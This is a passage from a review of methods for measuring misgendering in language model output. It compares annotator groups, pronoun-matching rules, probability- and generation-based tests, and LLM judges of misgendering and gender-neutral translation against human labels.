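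Respondents agreed less on what should happen after misgendering is detected than on whether to detect it. About two-thirds wanted automatic correction in AI-generated text, news articles and biographies, but only half wanted it on social media. Some wanted only a flag, so that they could interpret the text themselves. Others wanted the software to distinguish malicious misgendering from honest mistakes, a distinction that none of the three sets of labels makes.

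The respondents also doubted that software could handle quotations and slang, and feared that a system that flagged too much would censor content about gender-diverse people. They saw false positives as harmful too, so flagging every doubtful case is not a safe default for annotators. Some thought that no system could represent a fluid identity without making it rigid. A gender profile that people can change at any time would partly address this objection.

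Survey respondents said what they wanted but did not label any texts, so the survey cannot show whether their labels would differ from those of other annotators.

### Whether identity and experience change the labels

A direct test would give the same texts and profiles to transgender, non-binary and cisgender annotators and compare their labels. None of the three studies did this, so the closest evidence comes from similar tasks.

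In *Are Compliments Bad Now?*, Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues (2026) studied gender microaggressions at work. They wrote ten short dialogues, eight based on people's published accounts of microaggressions and two neutral. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely each dialogue was to contain a microaggression, and explained their ratings. The researchers recruited 141 people and excluded six whose answers appeared to be AI-generated, which left 44 men, 44 women and 47 non-binary people. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each dialogue ten times using the same definition.

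People and models gave similar ratings when the slight was obvious. They differed most over a dialogue in which an employee who has met all their targets is told to smile more and be warmer. Its average rating was 2.3 from men, 3.1 from women, 3.7 from non-binary people and 4.7 from the models. Ratings differed significantly by the rater's gender in four of the eight dialogues that contained microaggressions.

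Participants who had experienced such microaggressions also gave significantly higher ratings in four of the eight. But only 7 of the 44 men had experienced them, compared with 30 of the women and 27 of the non-binary people, so this comparison partly reflects gender. Comparing people of the same gender helps separate the two effects. In the dialogue about smiling, women averaged 3.4 with experience and 2.4 without it, and non-binary people averaged 4.0 and 3.2. The seven men with experience gave slightly lower ratings than the other men, but the group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

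The models' average rating was at least 4.66 for every dialogue with a microaggression, closest to the ratings from non-binary people with experience. But human annotators expressed doubt or asked for more context in about 8 per cent of their explanations, while the models did so in only one of 560. Lagos Rojas and colleagues argue that a high rating without attention to context is not the same as sensitivity, and that no single "gold standard" exists for microaggressions.

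That argument is reasonable, but the study cannot show that the models were wrong, because it deliberately has no correct answers. It also provides little evidence of how often the models would flag innocent but ambiguous remarks, because it includes only two neutral dialogues, both so plainly harmless that people and models rated them close to 1. Agreement within each group looks similar, with a Kendall's W of 0.55 for people and 0.51 for models, where 1 means all raters rank the dialogues identically. But W depends only on rankings, so it misses the most obvious difference between the groups, which is how high their ratings are.

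Microaggressions are also vaguer than misgendering. A rater's experience should matter little if a profile lists *she* and the text calls the person "he", but it could matter more in hard cases, such as a question that insinuates something about a person's gender or a text that avoids a person's pronouns.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, found a weaker effect of experience. They had 104 people rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, and recruited half of them for their direct experience of the topic. These people felt the posts were more relevant to them but did not rate them as more harmful. When annotators first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experiences, average ratings rose from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5, but agreement between annotators fell from an alpha of 0.11 to 0.07.

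The conversation may have reminded annotators of knowledge they would not otherwise have used, or it may have led them to think the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues prefer the first explanation, because the second should have pushed everyone towards the same answer. Both alphas are close to zero because the researchers chose posts that people were likely to read differently, and only 24 participants rated the posts about gender. Even so, the result suggests that recruiting transgender annotators and giving them strict rules might change the labels very little.

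People with a shared background don't necessarily agree either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) had three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects label every comment in their dialect for sexism. They had a definition, examples in their own dialect and pairs of similar comments of which only one was sexist. In one dialect, the strictest annotator still labelled 55.3 per cent of the comments sexist and the most lenient 33.2 per cent. Even if those two agreed on which comments were worst, they must have labelled at least 22 per cent of the comments differently, and a majority label conceals that disagreement.

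### Whose labels should be the reference

Subramonian and colleagues recommend that evaluations of misgendering centre the people it affects most. They left LLM judges out of their own study partly because a judge bypasses that kind of involvement. Researchers on related topics have put the principle into practice in several ways:

- For *Unequal Voices* (2025), a study of how language models portray queer people, the researchers used a recruitment site's filter to find annotators who were LGBTQ+ or transgender. A cisgender gay man would pass this filter, although he may know no more about neopronouns than anyone else.
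- For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse aimed mainly at women, two women who were native speakers labelled the texts in each language, and an expert settled their disagreements.
- For *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of 40,000 toxicity labels, half the labels came from members of the group that a post targets and half from other people. This design lets researchers compare the two groups instead of choosing between them in advance.

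Belonging to a community doesn't make someone an authority on every question about a text. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, compares the labels of 33 volunteers of various genders and sexualities with those of the main annotator. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1 (another statistic that corrects for chance), was 0.79 on what a slang term meant, 0.66 on whether the text was harmful, and only 0.22 on the writer's identity, which a short text often doesn't reveal.

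For misgendering, the best choice of annotator depends on what is in doubt. The person concerned decides which pronouns and terms belong in the profile, and annotators cannot overrule that. Any careful annotator can, after some training, judge whether "he" refers to Robin or to Marcus. Linguistic experts are useful here, particularly for the forms of neopronouns. People whose pronouns have been avoided are best placed to judge whether doing so is disrespectful, though they may disagree.

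Labelling misgendering in languages with more grammatical gender than English also requires native speakers, but they can disagree about the rules. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten speakers of each language to review their guidance on inclusive writing. German speakers were divided over the asterisk that some writers insert to make a noun gender-neutral, because the body that regulates German spelling has not accepted it. Of all the reviewers, 76 per cent had training in linguistics and 2 per cent were non-binary, so the panel had much more expertise in grammar than experience of being misgendered.

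Relying on the people most affected has drawbacks. There are fewer of them to recruit, they have to disclose their identity, and they may have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. *ALTO* trained its annotators to cope with distressing material before they began. Protecting annotators' privacy can also limit what others can check. Ovalle and colleagues protected their workers by not asking about gender, so nobody can check whether workers of different genders labelled the texts differently.

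A developer who can afford only one group of annotators can still keep each person's label as well as the majority's. The developer can then check whether a judge's label that differs from the reference label matches at least one annotator's or none.

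## Where rule-based detectors part from human labels

For the meta-evaluation of misgendering tests, Subramonian and colleagues had six models generate roughly 670,000 short passages. Two experts labelled 2,400 of them, and a program scored the rest by matching pronouns. This is the simplest way to detect misgendering, but it misses most of what a human reader notices.

### The first-pronoun rule

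Ovalle and colleagues devised the rule for TANGO, where each opening refers to one person with one set of pronouns. The program finds the first third-person pronoun in the model's continuation and counts the text as misgendering if that pronoun belongs to a different set. In the version that Subramonian and colleagues use, a text without any pronoun counts as correct. For example, if the opening calls Casey "they", a continuation whose first pronoun is "he" counts as misgendering, while one that only repeats "Casey" does not.

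The rule doesn't determine whom a pronoun refers to. Coreference software is designed to do this, and Ovalle and colleagues tried two such programs, Neuralcoref and a tool from AllenNLP, before abandoning the idea. They tested 30 versions of a sentence about a singer, varying the singer's name and pronouns. Both programs linked *he*, *she* and *they* to the singer every time, but never linked *ey*, *fae* or *xe*. Neuralcoref also changed "ey" to "hey". A detector built on either program would have failed for people who use neopronouns.

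Thirty versions of one sentence are a small test, but a larger one supports the objection. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,440 sentences that each mention two people, such as a counselor and a patient, and use one pronoun. The context makes clear which person the pronoun refers to. Two leading coreference systems, LingMess and CAW-coref, did well on *he* and *she*, but were close to the 50% expected by chance on *they* and far below it on *xe*. So *they* had caused no trouble in sentences about a lone singer, but was hard when a sentence mentioned a second person.

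The larger versions of FLAN-T5, a general language model that follows instructions, had no such gap between pronouns, and the best version reached an F1 of 0.89. But the sentences come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun and have opposite answers, and even the most consistent version got both right in only 51 per cent of pairs. In 2024, a language model could avoid the bias against neopronouns but could not reliably identify whom a pronoun referred to.

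### The check against crowd labels

Ovalle and colleagues compared their rule with the majority labels of crowd workers on 1,200 continuations.

| Model that wrote the text | Accuracy of the rule | Spearman correlation with the crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.851 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.888 | 0.56 |
| OPT | 0.945 | 0.84 |

The correlations are lower than the accuracies partly because correlation corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Ovalle and colleagues also report precision and recall but do not state which label they treat as positive, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the rule more often missed misgendering or flagged it by mistake.

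The rule did best on OPT, but OPT wrote the worst text. It often just repeated the prompt, and its vocabulary was far less varied than the other two models'. When a model copies an opening that uses "they" for Casey, the first pronoun is bound to be right, and human annotators will agree that it is. Part of the 0.945 therefore reflects OPT's repetitiveness. All three models are now obsolete, and the figures don't show how well the rule would do on the longer, more varied text that current models write.

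### Two ways of testing the same model

The rule can only be applied to text that a model has written, so it is used in generation-based testing. *MISGENDERED* and RUFF were designed for probability-based testing, which ranks candidate pronouns to fill a gap in a text. The meta-evaluation ranks them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. The averaging matters because models often split a neopronoun into several tokens.

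Subramonian and colleagues wanted to know whether the two methods give the same results. They tested two sizes each of Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Mixtral, all open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, on *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*. They converted each dataset so that both tests could use it:

- **From gap to free text.** They cut each *MISGENDERED* or RUFF item off just before the gap and let the model continue for 50 tokens, five times over. In a second version they filled the gap with the right pronoun, kept the rest of the sentence and let the model continue from there.
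- **From free text to gap.** They took a continuation of a TANGO opening, shortened it until it contained only one pronoun, and made versions with each of the four pronouns. They discarded continuations without a pronoun, since these have nothing to replace.

One *MISGENDERED* item gives Reise's pronouns as *xe/xem/xyrs*, describes Reise as stoic, and continues "[gap] rarely showed any emotion". In an example from Subramonian and colleagues' conference slides, the model ranks "He" highest for the gap, which counts as misgendering. But when it writes its own continuation, the model produces "Xe would never cry", which uses the correct pronoun.

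The results can differ because the two tests use different parts of the model's probabilities. If length is ignored, the probability-based test selects the pronoun *p* with the highest value of

> P(*p* | words before the gap) × P(words after the gap | words before the gap, *p*)

When a model writes its own text, it uses only the left-hand factor because the words after the gap do not exist yet. It also usually samples, so it sometimes writes a less likely pronoun.

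Suppose a model continues the Reise item with "xe" 60 per cent of the time and "he" 40 per cent. If the rest of the sentence is equally likely after either pronoun, the probability-based test selects "xe" and counts the item as correct, which conflicts with the 40 per cent of generated texts that misgender Reise. Now suppose the model assigns "rarely showed any emotion" three times as much probability after "he" as after "xe". The full sentence is then twice as likely with "he" (0.4 × 3 against 0.6 × 1), so the probability-based test counts the item as misgendering, which conflicts with the 60 per cent of generated texts that use "xe".

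### How often the two tests conflict

Across all models and datasets, the two tests conflicted on 20.2 per cent of items, and on 24.2 per cent of those about people who use *xe*. Two unrelated tests can conflict about as rarely by chance. If each marks 90 per cent of items as correct, they will conflict on about 18 per cent. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated results.

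| Dataset | Original test | Items per pronoun | Matthews correlation, by model and pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MISGENDERED* | Probability-based | 750 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | Probability-based | 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | Generation-based | 480 | 0.40 to 0.76 |

The figures for *MISGENDERED* and RUFF are for items cut off before the gap, but including the right pronoun made little difference. On these two datasets, knowing that a model passed one test on an item barely helps predict whether it passed the other. For example, Mixtral 8x22B ranked *xe* highest on every *MISGENDERED* item about someone who uses that pronoun, but did not always write it.

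Subramonian and colleagues conclude that models would be unlikely to generate the sentences in *MISGENDERED* and RUFF, which makes those sentences a doubtful basis for predicting what models do generate. The higher correlations for TANGO are consistent with this, because its gap sentences come from the models' own output. But this setup itself produces some agreement, since a model is likely to rank a pronoun highly in the context where it has just generated that pronoun.

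The generation-based results also varied between runs. When a model was given the same opening five times, it sometimes used the right pronoun in one continuation and a wrong one in another. In the *MISGENDERED* items, this happened most with *xe*. A single continuation per item is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats people who use neopronouns.

### Convergent validity

Two methods of measuring the same thing should give similar results. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls this convergent validity and defines it as the extent to which a measure correlates with other measures of the same concept whose validity is already established. An already validated measure is hard to find here, because neither kind of misgendering test has been the accepted standard for the other. Their disagreement shows that they are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which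 one is wrong.

Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the test that resembles the intended use, which means a probability-based test for systems that rank existing sentences, such as some speech recognisers, and a generation-based test for chatbots. Quick tests can also poorly predict what newer models write, though the evidence here concerns stereotypes rather than misgendering. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The answers broadly matched a survey of people in four countries. But when the models wrote scripts and other media about someone doing the same tasks, six of the eight made that person male significantly more often than their answers implied.

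Agreement between the two misgendering tests would not have shown that either was valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two poorly validated measures can agree because they share a flaw. In their example, a score for the risk of reoffending that counts arrests as crimes would probably correlate with other scores that do the same. Both misgendering tests look only at pronouns, so they could agree on every item and still miss a text that calls a man "girl", an error that only a comparison with human labels would reveal.

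### Where the rule and the experts disagreed

Subramonian and colleagues combined "correct" and "no pronoun" into one category to compare the rule's labels with the two experts' labels. The experts agreed with each other 96 per cent of the time, and for many of the models, the rule's labels matched theirs less often than that. The comparison favours the rule, because the experts had to agree on three categories and the rule's labels had to match theirs on only two.

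The examples of disagreement show three ways in which the rule fails.

**A wrong pronoun can follow a correct one.** In one prompt, Torre uses *he/him*, has had eye surgery and needs someone to read the paper aloud. Llama-3.1 70B completed the request with "him", then repeated the whole story with Torre's pronouns as *they/them*, and began it a third time with *she/her*. The rule checked no further than "him", so it counted the passage as correct.

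**The pronoun refers to someone else.** Reign also uses *he/him*. Mixtral 8x22B wrote a few sentences about Reign without a pronoun, then introduced a student called Winter and began a sentence with "Her pronouns". The rule treated "her" as a reference to Reign and flagged the passage.

**The pronoun does not refer to a person.** In a RUFF item, a dietitian who uses *he/him* recommends food diaries. Mixtral 8x7B wrote that people are better at writing things down "than at trying to remember them later", then correctly called the dietitian "he". The rule found "them", which refers to the things, before "he", so it flagged the passage as misgendering.

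The effect of the last failure depends on a person's pronouns. If the dietitian had used *they*, the rule would have counted "them" as a correct reference to the dietitian and missed the "he" that followed. Plural uses of *they* can add false positives for people who use *he*, *she* or *xe*, and hide real misgendering of people who use *they*. A comparison between these groups would be biased even if the overall error rate were low.

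The study probably understates how often the rule errs because of pronouns that refer to other people. Subramonian and colleagues left out the RUFF items that mention a second person, because the rule cannot handle them. They also noticed that models tend to give everyone in a passage the same pronouns, such as a doctor and a patient who both use *she*. A summary of a real meeting would usually include people with different pronouns, and the first pronoun in the text could refer to any of them.

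Counting every pronoun instead of only the first solves just part of the problem. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* does this with prompts adapted from TANGO, and calculates what share of the pronouns in the output belong to the expected set. The passage about Torre would now lose marks for "them" and "her", but the passage about Reign would still lose marks for Winter's "her". The index then combines the accuracy for each set of pronouns into one score:

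> score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

This score rewards equal accuracy across pronoun sets more than high accuracy. A model with 10 per cent accuracy on every set would have a standard deviation of zero and a perfect score of 1.

People also find it difficult to tell the uses of *they* apart, but recent language models do it well. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 language model configurations to classify 174 uses of *they* from Reddit as referring to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for the majority vote of the human annotators. The study did not test the dietitian's problem directly, because it excluded cases that remained ambiguous in context and had no category for references to things.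 It still suggests that a current model could avoid many errors that come from treating every *they* alike.

### What pronoun matching leaves out

The rule does not capture some of what the experts observed. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or occupation, and the rule counts every such passage as a success, so a model that never used a pronoun would get a perfect score. Suppose a model writes 100 passages about people who use *xe*, of which 40 contain no pronoun, 45 use *xe* and 15 use *he*. The rule gives a misgendering rate of 15 per cent, but the rate among the 60 passages with a pronoun is 25 per cent.

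Rule-based detectors also pass broken text for the same reason. One model continued a sentence about Virginia, who uses *xe*, with only a list of numbers. The experts' scheme classes this as "no pronoun", so the rule and the experts agree that there is no misgendering, but the output gives no evidence of whether the model can use *xe*. The Llama models produced much more repetitive text than the others, so some of the agreement between the rule and the experts on their output may be as uninformative as it was for OPT in 2023.

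The rule also ignores gendered nouns and adjectives that the context did not call for. These were much more common in passages based on *MISGENDERED* than in those based on RUFF, presumably because a first name and a statement of pronouns prompt a model to make assumptions about gender. A passage about Jordan, who uses *they*, continued with a first-person quotation from "a woman of color". One about Elizabeth, who uses *he*, referred to "his chosen name" and then added three sentences beginning with "She", including "She's transgender". The rule accepted this passage because "his" came first. A human reader would notice the later pronouns and might also ask why the model brought up Elizabeth's gender history when the prompt mentioned only a book.

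A longer word list would catch some of these cases but introduce new mistakes. In one passage based on RUFF, the model wrote that a nurse need not be "a female person" and could be male. The experts marked these words as unnecessary, but the words do not assign a gender to the nurse. A list that contains "female" would still flag them.

Subramonian and colleagues did not test LLM judges, partly because they doubted that judges would handle all pronouns equally well. Their results show where pronoun matching differs from expert labels, but not whether a judge would come closer to those labels. Unlike the rule, a judge can at least consider whom a pronoun refers to. Kotek and colleagues, for example, asked their judge which pronouns the text used for its main person, but the prompt also gave the pronouns that person should have, which might have influenced the judge's answers.

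### Pronoun matching in 2026

Researchers still use pronoun matching, including for models that process speech. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) played five models recordings of a male or female voice talking about a stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topic. They asked for a one-sentence, third-person summary and used word lists to count masculine and feminine pronouns. Pronoun matching suits this task better than free text because the summary is short and about the speaker. But the English lists contain no form of *they*, so the count cannot distinguish a summary that uses *they* from one that uses no pronoun.

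Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher use a more careful version in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (October 2026). They asked models to describe a speaker's voice and recorded whether *he*, *she* or *they* was most prominent in the answer, so a stray pronoun matters less than under the first-pronoun rule. They also removed recordings in which the speaker used a gendered pronoun, since a model might have repeated it.

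Answers with no pronoun or a tie went into a separate category. This revealed that one model, Qwen2-Audio, systematically avoided pronouns when the speaker was a woman. The first-pronoun rule would have counted all those answers as correct.

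## How LLM judges score against human labels

Unlike a pronoun-matching rule, an LLM judge can consider what a text means, so its labels should be closer to those of human annotators. In 2024, Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test for misgendering, comparing five language models with their crowd workers. Newer models have since replaced all five. Most of the later evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging whether a translation is gender-neutral.

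### Five judges of misgendering

The LLM judges labelled all 3,790 texts in *MISGENDERMENDER*, using gender profiles, five worked examples and much the same instructions as the human annotators. Hossain and colleagues had already removed the texts labelled "irrelevant", so the judges didn't have to identify posts about somebody else, which a detector in everyday use would have to do.

The two rule-based detectors and Perspective, the toxicity service, were run on the same texts. Perspective gives separate scores for toxicity and for attacks on someone's identity, and a score above 0.75 counted as a flag for misgendering. The table gives precision, recall and F1 as percentages. The last row is a calculated baseline for a program that flags every text.

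| Detector | X posts | YouTube comments | LLM-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.5 / 75.3 / **62.6** | 80.5 / 90.6 / **85.3** | 42.7 / 80.6 / **55.9** |
| PaLM | 33.0 / 77.8 / 46.3 | 61.0 / 90.6 / 72.9 | 36.1 / 79.5 / 49.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 11.1 / 71.6 / 19.2 | 36.7 / 88.6 / 51.9 | 31.8 / 72.6 / 44.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.6 / 56.8 / 15.0 | 30.4 / 67.5 / 41.9 | 28.5 / 84.0 / 42.5 |
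| Gemma-7B | 7.4 / 12.3 / 9.3 | 18.8 / 9.1 / 12.2 | 22.6 / 14.1 / 17.3 |
| Naive rule | 22.7 / 96.3 / 36.7 | 59.2 / 93.9 / 72.6 | 31.6 / 90.5 / 46.9 |
| Rule with coreference | 26.6 / 51.9 / 35.1 | 51.2 / 94.4 / 66.4 | 43.1 / 72.2 / 54.0 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 12.5 / 2.5 / 4.1 | 24.0 / 3.5 / 6.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 15.7 / 43.2 / 23.0 | 30.6 / 26.6 / 28.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
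| Flag everything | 6.8 / 100 / 12.7 | 21.9 / 100 / 36.0 | 25.5 / 100 / 40.6 |

GPT-4 had the highest F1 on every source. On X posts it was 26 points ahead of the better rule, but on generated text, which matters most for measuring a model's own behaviour, it was only 2 points ahead of the rule with coreference. That rule had slightly higher precision than GPT-4 and costs almost nothing to run.

PaLM found about as many cases of misgendering as GPT-4 did. On X posts, PaLM found 63 of the 81 cases and GPT-4 found 61. PaLM's F1 was lower because it flagged many more texts that the workers had not labeled as misgendering. The open-weight models did much worse. Llama-2 flagged more than 500 of the 1,199 X posts. Mixtral did only slightly better than flagging every text would, and Gemma did worse than that baseline on all three sources because it missed most of the misgendering.

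Perspective detected misgendering only when a text was also hostile in some other way. It missed the comment "It's a she!!" about Chaz Bono, a transgender man, and detected no misgendering in the generated text, which was polite.

The naive rule had the highest recall on X posts and generated text, as expected, because it flags every excluded word. On YouTube comments, however, the rule with coreference had slightly higher recall. That should be impossible if both rules use the same word lists, because the naive rule would flag every text that the coreference rule flags. The two programs must have differed in some other way, so these figures are weak evidence about whether adding coreference helps.

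### False positives in generated text

Roughly half of GPT-4's flags were wrong on both X posts and generated text, so its precision was about equally poor on each. However, the counts calculated from the published percentages differ greatly between the two.

| GPT-4 | X posts | YouTube comments | LLM-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgendering texts flagged | 61 of 81 | 310 of 342 | 212 of 263 |
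| Other texts flagged | 53 of 1,118 | 75 of 1,217 | 284 of 769 |
| Specificity | 95.3% | 93.8% | 63.1% |

(The paper prints 352 misgendering YouTube comments, but only 342 fits its total and its recall figures.)

On X posts, GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than one in twenty of the texts without misgendering. Its precision was still low, mainly because misgendering was so rare that a small error rate across 1,118 texts produced nearly as many false flags as the 61 correct ones. On generated text, it wrongly flagged more than one in three of the texts without misgendering. If its specificity had been as high as on X posts, its precision on generated text would have been about 85 per cent instead of 42.7.

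GPT-4 found four-fifths of the misgendering in generated text, but 57 per cent of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy was 67.5 per cent, below the 74.5 per cent that a program would get by flagging nothing. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because it gives no extra weight to the 212 real cases GPT-4 found. A team that had people check every flag could still have saved work by reading 496 texts instead of 1,032, though it would have missed 51 cases. A team that used the share of flagged texts as its misgendering rate would have reported 48 per cent, when the rate in the human labels was 25.5 per cent.

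Some of the generated texts are sentences from short biographies, but Hossain and colleagues deliberately made many of the others hard to label, so the texts are not typical of what a chatbot writes. They trace GPT-4's mistakes to coreference, quotations, questions and references to the past. The scores combine the biographies with the hard sentences, so GPT-4's false positive rate on ordinary generated prose is unknown, though it was probably lower. GPT-4 and PaLM also wrote some of the texts they judged, and the scores don't show whether either was more lenient towards its own writing.

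GPT-4 was far better at correcting misgendering than at detecting it. When Hossain and colleagues gave it only generated texts that misgendered someone, human raters found that it fixed 97 per cent of them and made unnecessary changes in 4.6 per cent. A rule-based editor fixed 78.7 per cent and made unnecessary changes in 28.1 per cent. GPT-4 could therefore choose the right words for each person, but it had difficulty deciding whether a text misgendered them, which the editing task did not require.

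GPT-4 matched the reference label on 86.4 per cent of the 3,790 texts. The fair comparison is with how often a single worker matched the majority label, not with the workers' 87.4 per cent agreement with one another. Assuming that at least two of the three workers agreed on every text, a single worker matched the majority about 94 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on how the 87.4 per cent was calculated. Workers have an advantage in this comparison because each one's vote helps decide the majority, but GPT-4 probably still fell short of an individual crowd worker.

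### What has changed since 2024

No later study appears to have run current models on *MISGENDERMENDER*. There also seem to be no published comparisons of LLM judges with human labels for pronoun errors in dialogue or for clinical notes about transgender patients.

Today's models would probably score higher than GPT-4, though only a new test against human labels could confirm this. Several of GPT-4's mistakes came from losing track of whom a word referred to, and language models have improved at related tasks. In Hartmann's 2026 test, for example, the best model classified uses of *they* more accurately than the majority vote of the human annotators. But the 2025 models in the study by Lagos Rojas and colleagues rated workplace remarks as microaggressions more readily than most people did. A judge with the same tendency could still flag too many harmless texts about transgender people, even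 if it tracked references correctly.

### The automatic grader in ProText

Kotek and colleagues published the closest later comparison in 2026, although their judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, is a model from 2024. The judge only had to identify which pronouns a rewrite used for its main person, a narrower task than detecting misgendering.

Two models each rewrote 640 texts with each of two prompts, producing 2,560 rewrites. The researchers scored the judge against human labels on 2,553 of them.

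| Pronouns in the rewrite (human label) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 684 |
| Masculine | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 598 |
| Neutral | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 755 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 516 |
| **Overall** | **0.78** | **0.71** | **0.71** | **2,553** |

An overall recall of 0.71 means the judge chose the same category as the humans for about 1,800 rewrites and a different one for about 750. This is a poor result for a task most readers would find easy.

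In most of its errors, the judge reported no pronoun for the main person when the rewrite contained one. Its precision of 0.43 and recall of 0.73 for "none" imply that it gave this label to roughly 880 rewrites, about 500 of them wrongly. Even if those 500 included every rewrite with a neutral pronoun that the judge mislabelled, they must also have included at least 230 of the 1,282 rewrites with masculine or feminine pronouns. The judge therefore overlooked a gendered pronoun in at least 18 per cent of the rewrites that had one.

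Some of these errors would not affect the reported rate. If the original called a firefighter "she" and the rewrite did too, missing the pronoun in the rewrite still leads to the right verdict, because the policy allows a rewrite to keep or drop pronouns. But if the original had no pronoun and the rewrite added "he", the same error hides the kind of gendering the dataset was designed to find.

Kotek and colleagues attribute the low score for "none" to texts in which the writer had introduced a second person, whose pronouns the judge could confuse with the main person's. The prompt may also have contributed, because when the original had no pronouns, it stated that there should be none. A judge that relied too heavily on this statement would report "none" even when the rewrite had added "he". Running the judge again without that statement would be a simple test.

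The comparison has two weaknesses. Human reviewers checked the judge's labels, and if they saw each label before deciding for themselves, they may have accepted some they would not have chosen, which would make the judge look more accurate than it was. There is also no figure for how often two reviewers agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement with the judge came from texts that people also find ambiguous. The reported misgendering rates are based on manual review as well as the judge, so the judge's errors did not necessarily affect them.

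### Judges of gender-neutral translation

Researchers have tested LLM judges more thoroughly on translation. English often leaves a person's gender open where other languages tend to specify it. For example, "Working as a teacher makes me happy" can be translated into Spanish with *profesor* (masculine), *profesora* (feminine) or the neutral *docente*. A gender-neutral translation avoids masculine and feminine forms when the English doesn't indicate the person's gender, and the judge has to decide whether a translation does this.

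Piergentili and colleagues compared four prompts for judging gender in translations. With two of them, the judge received only the translation and labelled it gendered or neutral. With the other two, it also received the English source and labelled the translation neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered. In each pair, one prompt had the judge label the sentence directly. The other had it first list every phrase that referred to people and mark each as masculine, feminine or neutral.

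One Spanish sentence from their tests says that citizens should not feel like victims of a swindle. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o marked *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") and *estafados* ("swindled") as masculine and wrong, since the English was neutral. It marked *víctimas sacrificadas* ("sacrificed victims"), which is grammatically feminine, as neutral because a *víctima* can be a person of any gender. It then labelled the sentence "wrongly gendered".

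The main test used European Parliament sentences translated from English into Italian, Spanish and German. For each language, 1,500 English sentences each had one gendered and one neutral human translation, so the right label was known. GPT-4o was the best of five judges. When the judges labelled the translations only as gendered or neutral, it reached 95.1 per cent accuracy in German and 90.7 per cent in Italian, where a classifier trained for that language reached 81.4 per cent. The four open-weight judges did not beat the classifier in Italian, though the largest, Qwen 2.5 72B, came close.

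Listing the phrases first made the judge's final labels more accurate in all three languages. One likely reason is that the judge then examines each reference to a person before forming an overall impression. But Piergentili and colleagues had no human labels for the phrases, so they could not check whether the lists were right. The judge's explanation for a correct label could still be wrong.

Accuracy was lower when the judge had to compare the translation with its source. In that task, the judge chooses from three labels instead of two and has to find the evidence about gender in another language. This result is more relevant to misgendering, because judging misgendering always requires comparing the text with a gender profile or a source.

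Professional translations are cleaner than model output, so Piergentili and colleagues also used 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4 that experts had labelled. This time GPT-4o beat the trained classifier only slightly, and listing the phrases helped only the best judges. Most judges were about equally good at not passing gendered translations as neutral, and differed mainly in how many neutral translations they wrongly called gendered. Similarly, most of the weaker misgendering judges of 2024 found plenty of real cases but flagged too many others.

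### A test on 1,000 machine translations

In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on more varied output. Native speakers labelled 1,000 translations by five open-weight models into Spanish, Italian, Greek and German as gendered or neutral. Two judges then labelled the same translations, using the prompt that shows the source and asks for the phrases first.

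| Language | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: macro-F1 | Qwen2.5-72B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Greek | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| **All** | **0.92** | **0.87** | **0.85** | **0.80** |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for gendered and neutral translations, so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. Half the English sentences specified a gender, and the models often used gendered forms for the others too, so gendered translations must have outnumbered neutral ones. A judge could therefore get fairly high accuracy while being unreliable about neutral text, which makes macro-F1 more informative than accuracy here. In Greek, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.89 but a macro-F1 of only 0.80.

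The results also vary by language. GPT-4o was wrong about 4 per cent of the Spanish translations and 11 per cent of the Greek and German ones, so a single overall figure would mislead anyone comparing models across languages. Qwen's overall accuracy may be misreported. Savoldi and colleagues give it as 0.85, but Qwen's scores in the four languages, each with the same number of translations, average 0.87.

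Savoldi and colleagues considered GPT-4o good enough to score their main experiments. When they studied which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen's translations, they used human labels instead, to keep the judge's errors out of the analysis. They also warn that GPT-4o is a commercial model that its owner can change or withdraw, which would make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

### How far the translation results carry over

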